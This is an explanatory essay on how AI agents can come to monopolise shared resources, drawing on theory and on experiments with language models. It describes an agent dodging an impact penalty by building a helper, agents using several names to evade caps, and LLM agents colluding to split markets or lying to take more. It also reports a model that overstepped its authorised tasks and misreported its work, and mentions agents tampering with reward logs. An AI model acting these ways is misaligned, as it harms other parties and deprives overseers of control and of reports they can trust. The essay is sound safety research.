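Suppose a program divides 12 units of computing time among agents A, B and C by maximising the Nash product of the points they earn from it, which gives each of them 4 units. If C is new to the team and nobody has added it to the formula, A and B get 6 units each and C gets nothing, because maximising the Nash product guarantees a share only to the agents included in it.

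Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world by a set of attributes, such as C's computing time, and people want as much of each as possible. A robot receives a proxy, which is an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. Their first theorem has three conditions:

- All the attributes draw on one budget, so raising any of them uses up some of what is available for the rest.
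- The proxy rises whenever an attribute it mentions rises, however high that attribute already is.
- The robot optimises the proxy completely, and the world settles into a final state.

Every attribute that the proxy doesn't mention then ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise one that the proxy does mention. That would increase the robot's score, so the state couldn't have been the final one.

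The theorem doesn't apply if C's computing time comes from a separate machine, because A and B then can't gain from C's loss. It also doesn't apply to a capped goal, because the proxy stops rising at the cap, although spare credits can still help an agent reach the cap more reliably.

The harm from leaving an attribute out of the objective depends on how far that attribute can fall. Suppose that pushing any attribute far enough always makes the world either impossible or very bad (formally, the possible states that people rate at least *u* form a compact set for every *u*). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes people's utility below any level we choose, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. C's share can't fall below zero, so the damage is limited to the harm of C having nothing. That harm is small if C runs a test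 that can wait until tomorrow, but large if C runs a hospital's alarm system.

The harm may not show at first. In one of their examples, a company's system chooses what to show people online. The company cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy mentions only revenue and engagement. Well-being would be the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement and raises both at the same pace:

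| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

A designer who evaluated the system midway would see a real improvement and might conclude that the proxy was good enough.

One remedy is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. The remedy also preserves the starting distribution, so a newcomer like C would keep whatever it had when the program started, which might be nothing.

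Another remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. If the robot can waste resources, this remedy guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before anyone reacts. Switching the robot off immediately then gives the best guaranteed result.

If the robot wastes nothing, people can improve the world step by step by listing the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the budget they use. In the example, people list revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5, and then they should stop the system.

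This requires regular supervision, and a robot that doesn't interfere with the reviews and changes the world slowly compared with the time between them. An agent that can lock a well in one step could shut the others out before the next review.

### Power placed in a helper

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve itself. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how an agent can avoid this penalty by building another agent.

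In one grid world, an agent's goal is for a robot to reach a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could reach a red one. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red button, so the agent would incur a penalty by taking it. Instead, the agent assembles a second robot from parts lying nearby and sends it along the short route. The agent stays where it is, so its own distance from the red button doesn't change.

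The trick requires the agent to give up some control over the helper. If the helper would obey an order to turn towards the red button, the agent could get the button pressed with one command, and the penalty would include that ability.

How much a helper can do depends on what the penalty compares the current state with:

| Comparison | What the penalty covers | Effect of a helper |
|---|---|---|
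| One step of doing nothing | Any change in the agent's power | Removes the penalty entirely |
| Never having acted | Gains in power | Mostly avoids it, but the helper can't press the red button itself |
| Never having acted | Losses of power | Doesn't avoid it |

The first row is the comparison AUP normally uses. The agent programs the helper to do nothing for its first two turns, so that building it doesn't affect how quickly the agent could reach the red button. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing, which by definition carries no penalty, and the helper can then take any action.

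Suppose that A wants water from the well for its garden, and that AUP tracks how many buckets A could draw. A builds a helper that locks the well and pours all ten buckets a day onto the garden, with one exception. If A ever tries to draw as many buckets as it can, the helper must let it draw exactly as many as it could have drawn without the helper. The number of buckets A could draw is therefore unchanged, so the penalty is zero. A never tries, so the helper keeps pouring all the water onto the garden and B gets none.

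Armstrong objects that one obvious reply, counting the helper's power as A's, requires a definition of a helper. An agent could also push a boulder down the short route, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved by turning towards the red button. A robot that can't turn because of its program is hard to distinguish from a boulder that can't turn because of its momentum.

An agent may not need a helper. If it can block itself from turning, it can walk the short route, because it can no longer reach the red button from there. The general weakness is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, which the agent can change by restricting its own future actions.

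Turner, who developed AUP, proposed penalising an agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. A helper that serves this goal should then count as a gain in power. But the revised penalty still compares each action with one step of doing nothing. Armstrong pointed out that the agent can program the helper to restrain the agent for one turn if the helper is finished on time. Finishing on time and pausing for a turn then look equally good, so the penalty doesn't deter the agent from finishing. Turner accepted that none of his revisions had solved this problem and took that as some evidence that it was harder than the others, though he still expected a better design to solve it.

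The revision also gives up part of what made AUP attractive, because a penalty that tracks only the main goal doesn't discourage side effects.

A different approach is to require every helper to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal so that creating incorrigible helpers lowers its score. The requirement also covers any agents those helpers create. The method assumes that the designer already knows which actions create incorrigible agents, but the paper doesn't fully define these actions. For the near future, *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests checking for actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, a test that would miss the boulder.

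*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on how often an agent that creates other agents violates its safety conditions. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its values and how well it plans.

Corrigibility lets people end a monopoly, but it doesn't necessarily prevent one. A corrigible helper could still lock the well, and B would have no water until somebody noticed and ordered the helper to open it.

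### One agent under several names

Helpers also weaken a cap. If no agent may hold more than 25% of a pool, an agent with three helpers can control all of it. Registering under four names is easier than recruiting helpers. Although one agent then holds the whole pool, the equality metric calculated from the four accounts is 1, which indicates perfect equality.

Several of the rules discussed so far have this problem:

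| Rule | Result with one name | Result with more names |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 25% per account | 25% of the pool | 100% with four names |
| Nash product for A, B and C, 12 units | A gets 4 units | A gets 7.2 units with three names |
| Tax per unit equal to the number of units the account takes, for 12 units | Tax of 144 | Tax of 36 with four names |
| Kelly's bidding, 30 of the 50 dollars bid for 100 credits | 60 credits | 60 credits |

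The first three rules favour accounts that hold little. This protects equality, but it also lets an agent gain by splitting its account. Kelly's mechanism allocates the resource by dollars alone, so 30 dollars buy as much under three names as under one.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions in which bidders can bid on combinations of goods and may use several names. It begins with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which allocates the goods to maximise their total value and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. If everyone has only one name, bidding honestly is always a best strategy.

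Suppose two agents compete for a machine in the morning and in the afternoon. Agent 1 values each half-day at 7. Agent 2 has a job worth 12 that needs the whole day.

- Under one name, agent 1 wins both half-days and pays 12, because agent 2 would otherwise have got 12.
- Under two names, agent 1 bids 7 for the morning with one and 7 for the afternoon with the other. Without the first name, the other bidders would get 12 between them. With it, they get 7. The first name therefore pays 5, and so does the second, which makes 10 in total.

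An agent can even win a resource it hardly wants. Suppose each half-day is worth only 1 to agent 1, but it bids 100 under each of its names. Without the first bid, the second would still beat agent 2's, so the first doesn't leave the other bidders worse off and agent 1 pays nothing for it. The same is true of the second bid, so agent 1 gets the machine for free and agent 2 can't use it at all.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can be both efficient and false-name-proof. An auction is efficient if the total value is always as high as possible, and false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is always a best strategy. The example shows why:

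- Suppose an auction has both properties, and two separate agents value the morning and the afternoon at 7 each, while a third values the whole day at 12. The first two have to win, since 14 is more than 12.
- Neither can pay more than about 5. An agent that valued its half-day at just over 5 would also have to win, and couldn't pay more than that value. An agent that values it at 7 could otherwise pay less by claiming the lower value.
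- A single agent that values each half-day at 7 could use two names and pay about 10 for both. The auction therefore can't charge it more than that under one name.
- Now suppose an agent values each half-day at 5.5. It should lose to the third agent, because 11 is less than 12. But if it claims to value each at 7, it wins both for about 10 and gains 1. Honest bidding isn't its best strategy, so no such auction can exist.

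The VCG mechanism is, however, false-name-proof if the units are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to any bidder than the last. API credits might meet this condition, but not if an agent needs 50 credits to finish a job and 49 are useless. Even when the condition holds, the mechanism maximises total value, so it would give all 12 units of computing time to A, the most productive agent.

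Outside that exception, designers have to accept a less efficient allocation. The simplest option is to sell the whole resource as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. A bidder gains nothing from using a second name, because it can only raise the price, but the auction always produces a monopolist. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same three researchers, presents another auction that withstands false names. In simulations, this auction achieved a higher total value than selling everything in one bundle, but it doesn't guarantee the highest possible total.

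*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) cites a proof that, under a mild condition, no false-name-proof auction of *m* goods can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the maximum total value, or about 18% for ten goods. If the auction must also withstand bidders who withdraw some of their bids, the limit falls to 1/*m*, or 10% for ten goods. Selling everything to one bidder already guarantees 1/*m*, so no auction that meets this stricter requirement has a better worst case than one that creates a monopoly.

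Auctions that spread through a social network, where bidders invite their contacts, do even worse. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) proves that if such an auction withstands fake identities, never loses money and never leaves an honest bidder worse off, it can't guarantee any positive fraction of the maximum. These are all worst-case results, and a typical auction may do much better.

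The designer can also apply the cap to owners instead of accounts. This is easy for a company that runs all the agents. On the open internet, someone has to verify who owns each account, which takes work, exposes private information, and gives the verifier the power to exclude agents.

### Equal totals, separate monopolies

Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computing time and 100 API credits. They could each take half of both, or one could take all the computing time and the other all the credits. Each agent holds 100 units in either case, so the equality metric calculated from their totals is 1. But with the second division, anyone who needs computing time depends on one agent, and anyone who needs credits depends on the other.

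*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found language models dividing markets in this way. Two agents based on the same model each ran a firm that could produce two products, A and B. In the main version, the first firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm had the opposite costs. As in the pasture game, the price of each product fell as the firms supplied more of it. If they supplied *Q* units of a product between them, its price was 100 − *Q*/2.

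Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could keep notes from one round to the next but couldn't communicate, and they didn't know the game would last 50 rounds.

In one run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up as the only seller of one product. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one sells everything. It reached 1 for both products. Consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did, fell to about 73% of what it would have been if each firm had chosen the best quantities for a single round.

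We can work out from the costs and prices why the agents benefit from this arrangement:

| | Both firms sell both products | Each firm sells only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,689 | 1,800 |
| Largest share of each product | 64% | 100% |
| *E* calculated from profits | 1 | 1 |

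The first column is the Nash equilibrium for a single round, and the second is what a monopolist that owned both firms would choose. Consumer surplus in the second column is 67% of that in the first, so the agents came close to full collusion.

The second firm could gain in the short run by returning to the market for A. If the first firm keeps selling 60 units of A, the second can sell 20 units at 60 dollars and earn an extra 200 dollars in that round. But if the first firm responds by competing in both markets from then on, the second earns 356 dollars less in every later round. Staying out is therefore more profitable if the second firm's discount factor is above 0.36, which requires little patience.

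Lin and colleagues report that agents didn't return to markets they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. One GPT-4.1 agent's notes give some support for this, as it planned to watch for its competitor's return or sudden retaliation. But the notes of a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent show that it was considering going back into a market.

The prompt may also have encouraged the agents to specialise, because it mentioned that producing very little or none of a product could be justified. Some specialisation makes sense without collusion, since each firm makes one product more cheaply. However, Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a run where the costs differed by only 1 dollar. Many of the six models could divide the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm buyers. All the experiments had just two firms and two products.

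Rewarding the agents for each other's success wouldn't prevent this division. Both firms earn more in the second column, so the total, the Nash product and max-min all favour it if the designer calculates them from the firms' profits. An agent rewarded for its competitor's profits as well as its own has more reason to collude than one rewarded only for its own. The objective again leaves out people it affects, this time the buyers.

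If the designer adds consumer surplus to the joint objective with the same weight as profit, the best price falls to the production cost of 40 dollars. But each product would still have only one seller, because it costs the other firm more to make. Buyers would then depend on that seller to keep its price low.

A designer who wants more than one seller has to measure and limit shares of each product separately, as a team would have to limit computing time and credits separately. This loses some of the benefit of specialisation. In the first column, about 27 units of each product come from the firm that spends 50 dollars to make each unit rather than 40.

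### When the agent learns a different goal

All these agents maximise the objective as written, but training can also produce an agent with a different goal. Suppose an agent trains on jobs with a limit of 20 credits, and none of them needs more than 15. It gets the same reward whether it has learned to respect the limit or only to finish the job, and the difference appears when a later job needs 30. An agent may also learn to tamper with its reward, for example by editing its log of credits used. Designers can add training jobs that tempt the agent to exceed its limit, but an agent that learns to stop there may also give up too early on other jobs. OpenAI encountered a similar trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its planned release in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended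 to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at completing tasks, and that OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the problem. The tests don't establish what goal the model had learned.

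## Do language-model agents share when told to?

A language-model agent usually gets its objective as a sentence in its prompt, the text it reads before it acts. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The model interprets the sentence, and habits from its earlier training also affect how it acts. In the orchard, by contrast, rewards changed each agent's network over thousands of games, and no agent read a description of what it was rewarded for. A designer can rewrite a prompt in seconds, but has no mathematical reason to expect the agent to maximise the objective in it. The language models that bid for a resource closely followed their instruction to maximise earnings, but some of the models with a target kept consuming long after they had reached it.

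### Donating to agents that have run out

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tested whether one sentence makes agents share. Five language models take part in a small economy for 30 rounds. Each holds its own energy and pays for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. The cost of a response is

$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. A response of 4,000 tokens costs 120 units for a model of size 4 and 180 for one of size 9.

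Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and twelve questions are available each round. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. Instead of answering a question, an agent can donate energy to another or sit out the round. An agent that runs out of energy stops acting until another agent donates to it.

Hansen and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt five times each, with the same sets of questions. One version contained the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your own energy." The other contained "Your goal is to maximize the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined." Both also included an instruction to try to stay active.

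| Model | Rounds active, own energy | Rounds active, total energy | Earned per unit spent, own energy | Earned per unit spent, total energy | Actions spent donating, total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
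| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

No agent donated when told to maximise its own energy. Under the other instruction, the two larger models received 59 donations over the five runs, and no other model received more than three. The larger models stayed active for longer, but two of the smaller models now sometimes ran out of energy themselves.

The sentence clearly changed what the agents did, but the donations probably didn't serve the goal as written. A donation only moves energy from one agent to another, so it raises the total only if the recipient then earns more than it spends. Qwen3.5-9B earned 36 units for every 100 it spent, so an agent that maximised the total would usually have left it inactive, for the same reason that maximising a plain total gave all 12 units of computing time to the most productive agent. These agents seem to have read the sentence as a request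 to help one another.

Under the group instruction, no agent earned more than it spent. This is partly an accounting effect, because a donation seems to count as spending for the donor but doesn't count as earnings for the recipient. The smaller models also attempted more hard questions in most versions of the experiment, and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B rarely got those right.

The agents donated to revive each other, not to even out their holdings. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same amount of energy per token, no agent ran out of energy or donated, whichever sentence was in the prompt. Agents might therefore not share if a monopolist left the others just enough to keep going.

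In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that no one could earn anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all and only under the selfish instruction. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and, unlike the beam in the orchard, didn't secure the reward for the saboteur, so the result is weak evidence of what agents would do if they gained by excluding others.

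Agents could also influence each other by exchanging recommendations before each decision. Under the selfish instruction, they more often recommended the same question to several others while planning to do something else themselves. If the others followed this advice, they would have to split the reward.

These are small models, and five runs are few for results that varied this much. Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change the behaviour a good deal. Each agent's energy was private, and only the questions were open to all of them. The experiment therefore tests whether agents give away what they have, not whether they deplete a common stock or whether one of them monopolises it.

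### A common stock among equals

Most tests of how language models manage a shared resource derive from GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Groups of agents with the same role and rights manage a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem over repeated rounds. According to Borah's summary, only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of what they took. GovSim mainly tested whether agents would deplete the resource, since no agent had special control over it.

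Borah's own games, which he calls SovSim, use the twelve-round length and several measures from GovSim. In the version where all four agents have equal power, ten of eleven models kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. The exception, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs. Payoffs were also almost equal.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, did as well as GPT-5 in Borah's game, so the result doesn't show that models have improved since GovSim. Unlike GovSim, Borah's game also pays every agent a share of whatever stays in the pool, so even a short-sighted agent has some reason to leave money there.

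Newer models did much worse when the resource couldn't quite meet everyone's needs. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent represented a household with solar panels that had 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needed 10 kWh at night, so the four were 11 kWh short in total. They could cover the shortfall by drawing on the reserve, buying expensive energy from the grid, or switching off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand each.

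The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, gaining *rK*/4 per round, where *K* is its capacity and *r* its rate of renewal. The researchers varied only *r*. They measured how far below half full the reserve was on average, on a scale from 0 (never below half full) to 1 (always empty).

| Most the reserve can regain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
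| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents had instructions to keep their own electricity running throughout the simulation. The prompt included an explanation that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve it. In the last row, the reserve ended up nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents had to buy energy from the grid, almost all of it in the second half of the run.

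The agents could have avoided this with fairly small cuts in demand. In the last row, demand exceeds the highest possible renewal by 1.83 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh per agent. Each agent could switch off more than six times that amount.

Selfishness alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four selfish agents would do if each chose a fixed policy to maximise its own discounted service. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agents preserved the reserve. Less patient agents, with a factor of 0.90, depleted it about as badly as Grok-4.3 did. A loss ten rounds away counts for about 60% of an immediate one at 0.95 and 35% at 0.90. The language models may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve renews or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's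 shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference to the other two.

All of this concerns depletion of the reserve. Even a very greedy agent would have had little chance of monopolising it, because no agent could request more than it needed, and if the reserve ran short, every agent received the same fraction of its request.

### When one agent may take the rest

The king game makes a monopoly possible because the king can take everything the other three agents, the "peasants", leave in the pool. Borah also tested a version in which the king first tells the peasants how much is in the pool and may lie about it. He ran each version five times with each of eleven models, using the same model for all four roles.

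In this table, the king's share is the fraction the king took of what the peasants had left, averaged over the rounds. *E* is the equality metric calculated from payoffs.

| Model | Rounds the pool lasted | King's share | *E* | King's share if it may lie | *E* if it may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 30% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 12.0 | 15% | 0.96 | 52% | 0.88 |
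| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.4 | 26% | 0.98 | 30% | 0.96 |
| o3 | 7.2 | 42% | 0.97 | 21% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 | 38% | 0.95 | 59% | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0 | 40% | 0.86 | 87% | 0.60 |
| Grok-4.1 | 2.0 | 48% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 1.2 | 90% | 0.93 | 80% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 96% | 0.65 | 96% | 0.55 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.0 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.40 |

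With an honest king, two of the eleven models took everything left in every run. Whether this is a monopoly depends on how much the peasants had already taken. The o4-mini king took 90% of the remainder, but its peasants had nearly emptied the pool before its turn, so the payoffs were almost equal. Gemma-3-27B is a much clearer case of monopoly. Its *E* of 0.475 means that if the peasants took equal amounts, they got 9 dollars each and the king got 93, or 78% of the whole pool.

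The most extreme result came from Grok-4.1 playing a king that was allowed to lie. The king took all 120 dollars in the first round, which ended the game with the minimum *E* of 0.25. This happened in all five runs, but Borah used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so five identical runs aren't much stronger evidence than one.

Some kings took far more than was good for them. In one run, the peasants left 78 dollars and the GPT-4o-mini king took 72. This earned it 24 + 1.5 = 25.5 dollars and destroyed the pool. If it had taken 18, it would have earned 6 + 15 = 21 dollars that round, and the remaining 60 dollars would have doubled, returning the pool to 120. If the peasants had kept taking the same amount, the king would have earned about 250 dollars over twelve such rounds. In its written reasoning, the king compared payoffs for the current round only.

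GPT-4o-mini could do the arithmetic when asked directly. In a separate test, it chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions about how much to take, but it didn't use this ability as king.

Some peasants also depleted the pool because they expected the king to monopolise it. Those played by o3 and o4-mini reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum of 30 dollars. In the orchard, by contrast, depletion outside the guarded patch came first and helped one agent gain control of the remaining trees.

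Gemini-3.1-Flash did nearly the opposite. Its peasants always took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount, while its king did so in only one round in twelve. The pool survived because the king made up for the peasants' overuse.

The prompt included the rules, the payoff formula and the king's right to take everything, but no instruction to share or to maximise. The game therefore shows what models do by default with this kind of power. Borah's experiments don't include a sentence about everyone's payoffs like the one in the Energy Society, though one would be easy to add.

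### What changed the king's behaviour

Borah also ran a "boss" game, in which the last agent to move had the same 30-dollar limit as everyone else. Across the six models he compared in detail, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. With GPT-5, it lasted all twelve rounds with a boss and fewer than four with a king. Both games used the same payoff formula, so limiting the dominant agent's actions made the pool last longer without changing that agent's objective.

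The models' written reasoning changed too. When GPT-5 was the boss, human readers judged that 80% of its reasoning samples showed concern for the group. The share fell to 25% when it was the king and to zero when it could also lie. Each figure comes from only about ten samples.

The option to lie mainly affected how the resource was divided. In the six models, the average time before the pool collapsed didn't change significantly, but the king's share of the remainder rose from about 56% to 65% and *E* fell by about 0.1. The kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly understating the pool, presumably so that the peasants would take less. The prompt invited this by stating that the announcement didn't need to be true. Still, an agent that controls information about a resource can evidently use that control to get a larger share without any extra right to the resource.

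Changing the titles made almost no difference. For two models, Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D" and "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still took 98% of the remainder, and GPT-4o still took 30%. Sampling answers more randomly didn't change the overall pattern either, though GPT-4o then failed to sustain the pool in one run out of five.

Other changes in wording might matter more. Borah adapted his games from a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. In that experiment, people playing the king took much more when the money started as common property than when it started as private endowments that people could contribute to a group fund, even though the payoffs were the same.

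Some kings took less while there were future rounds to consider, but not once there were none left. When GPT-4o was king, it took about 15 dollars a round until the eleventh round and about 75 in the last. It wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability" any more. An agent that expects to be replaced, or to move on to another task, may reason the same way.

### Leaving punishment to others

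The peasants in these games can't fine the king and can only respond by taking more themselves. Among the learning agents that Hughes and colleagues trained, fines from envious agents stopped over-harvesting. But a fine reduces the reward of the agent that imposes it and benefits everyone else, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others.

Language models trained to reason seem to share less than other models. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play public-goods games, in which each agent can contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. Some agents could also pay to punish those that contributed little. According to Borah, the reasoning models contributed less than the others and avoided paying to punish, which left both the group and its members worse off. A designer therefore can't assume that more capable agents will make one another share.

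Pressure to survive also has inconsistent effects. Hansen and colleagues cite a simulation where it led agents to form more cooperative societies, and a debating experiment where it made them compete so hard that they did the task worse.

Communication may be easier to rely on, at least for avoiding accidental conflicts. When Hansen and colleagues removed the round of recommendations from the Energy Society, the number of times several agents chose the same question rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the selfish instruction, and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the group instruction. Even selfish agents gain by not splitting a reward, but an agent that wants the whole pool has no such reason to coordinate.

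### Models that divide a resource among others

A designer could also have a separate model allocate the resource, rather than the agents competing for it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models in this role. The allocator, which gains nothing itself, assigns tasks one at a time to twelve smaller models of very different ability, and each task counts as a benefit to the model that receives it.

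After every round, the allocator learns how efficient and fair its assignments have been. Efficiency is the number of successful answers divided by their cost. Fairness is the equality metric applied to the number of tasks each recipient got, and the final score is efficiency multiplied by fairness. The tasks come in 63 sequences in which the same recipients tend to do best throughout, so an allocator can improve efficiency by favouring them.

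| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, best combined score | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2-0711, fairest model | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| GPT-5-High, least fair model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of those with the best record | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

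If *k* of the twelve recipients shared all the tasks equally, fairness would be *k*/12. GPT-5-High's division was therefore about as fair as splitting all the tasks equally among five recipients. Kimi-K2's was about as fair as an equal split among seven or eight. No model came close to giving all the tasks to one recipient, but all of them distributed the tasks less equally than random choice did.

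The models gained less efficiency from this inequality than they could have. The rule that favoured recipients with the best record was far more efficient than any of the models, and the rule that chose whoever had received the fewest tasks was far fairer. Both had higher combined scores than all 20 models. But the combined score is a poor guide for someone worried about concentration, because a rule about as unequal as giving everything to three recipients still scored higher than every language model.

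These models date from 2025 or earlier. The allocators saw only the three most recent rounds in detail, which may have made it harder for them to keep the distribution equal. Doing well in ordinary conversation didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on a popular ranking based on users' preferences but came nineteenth here.

Shi and colleagues also found that adding threats or temptations to the allocator models' prompts could make the division fairer and less efficient, while limiting the length of the models' answers made them favour efficiency even more. If competing agents can send messages to the allocator, they may therefore be able to influence what it gives them without changing its objective.
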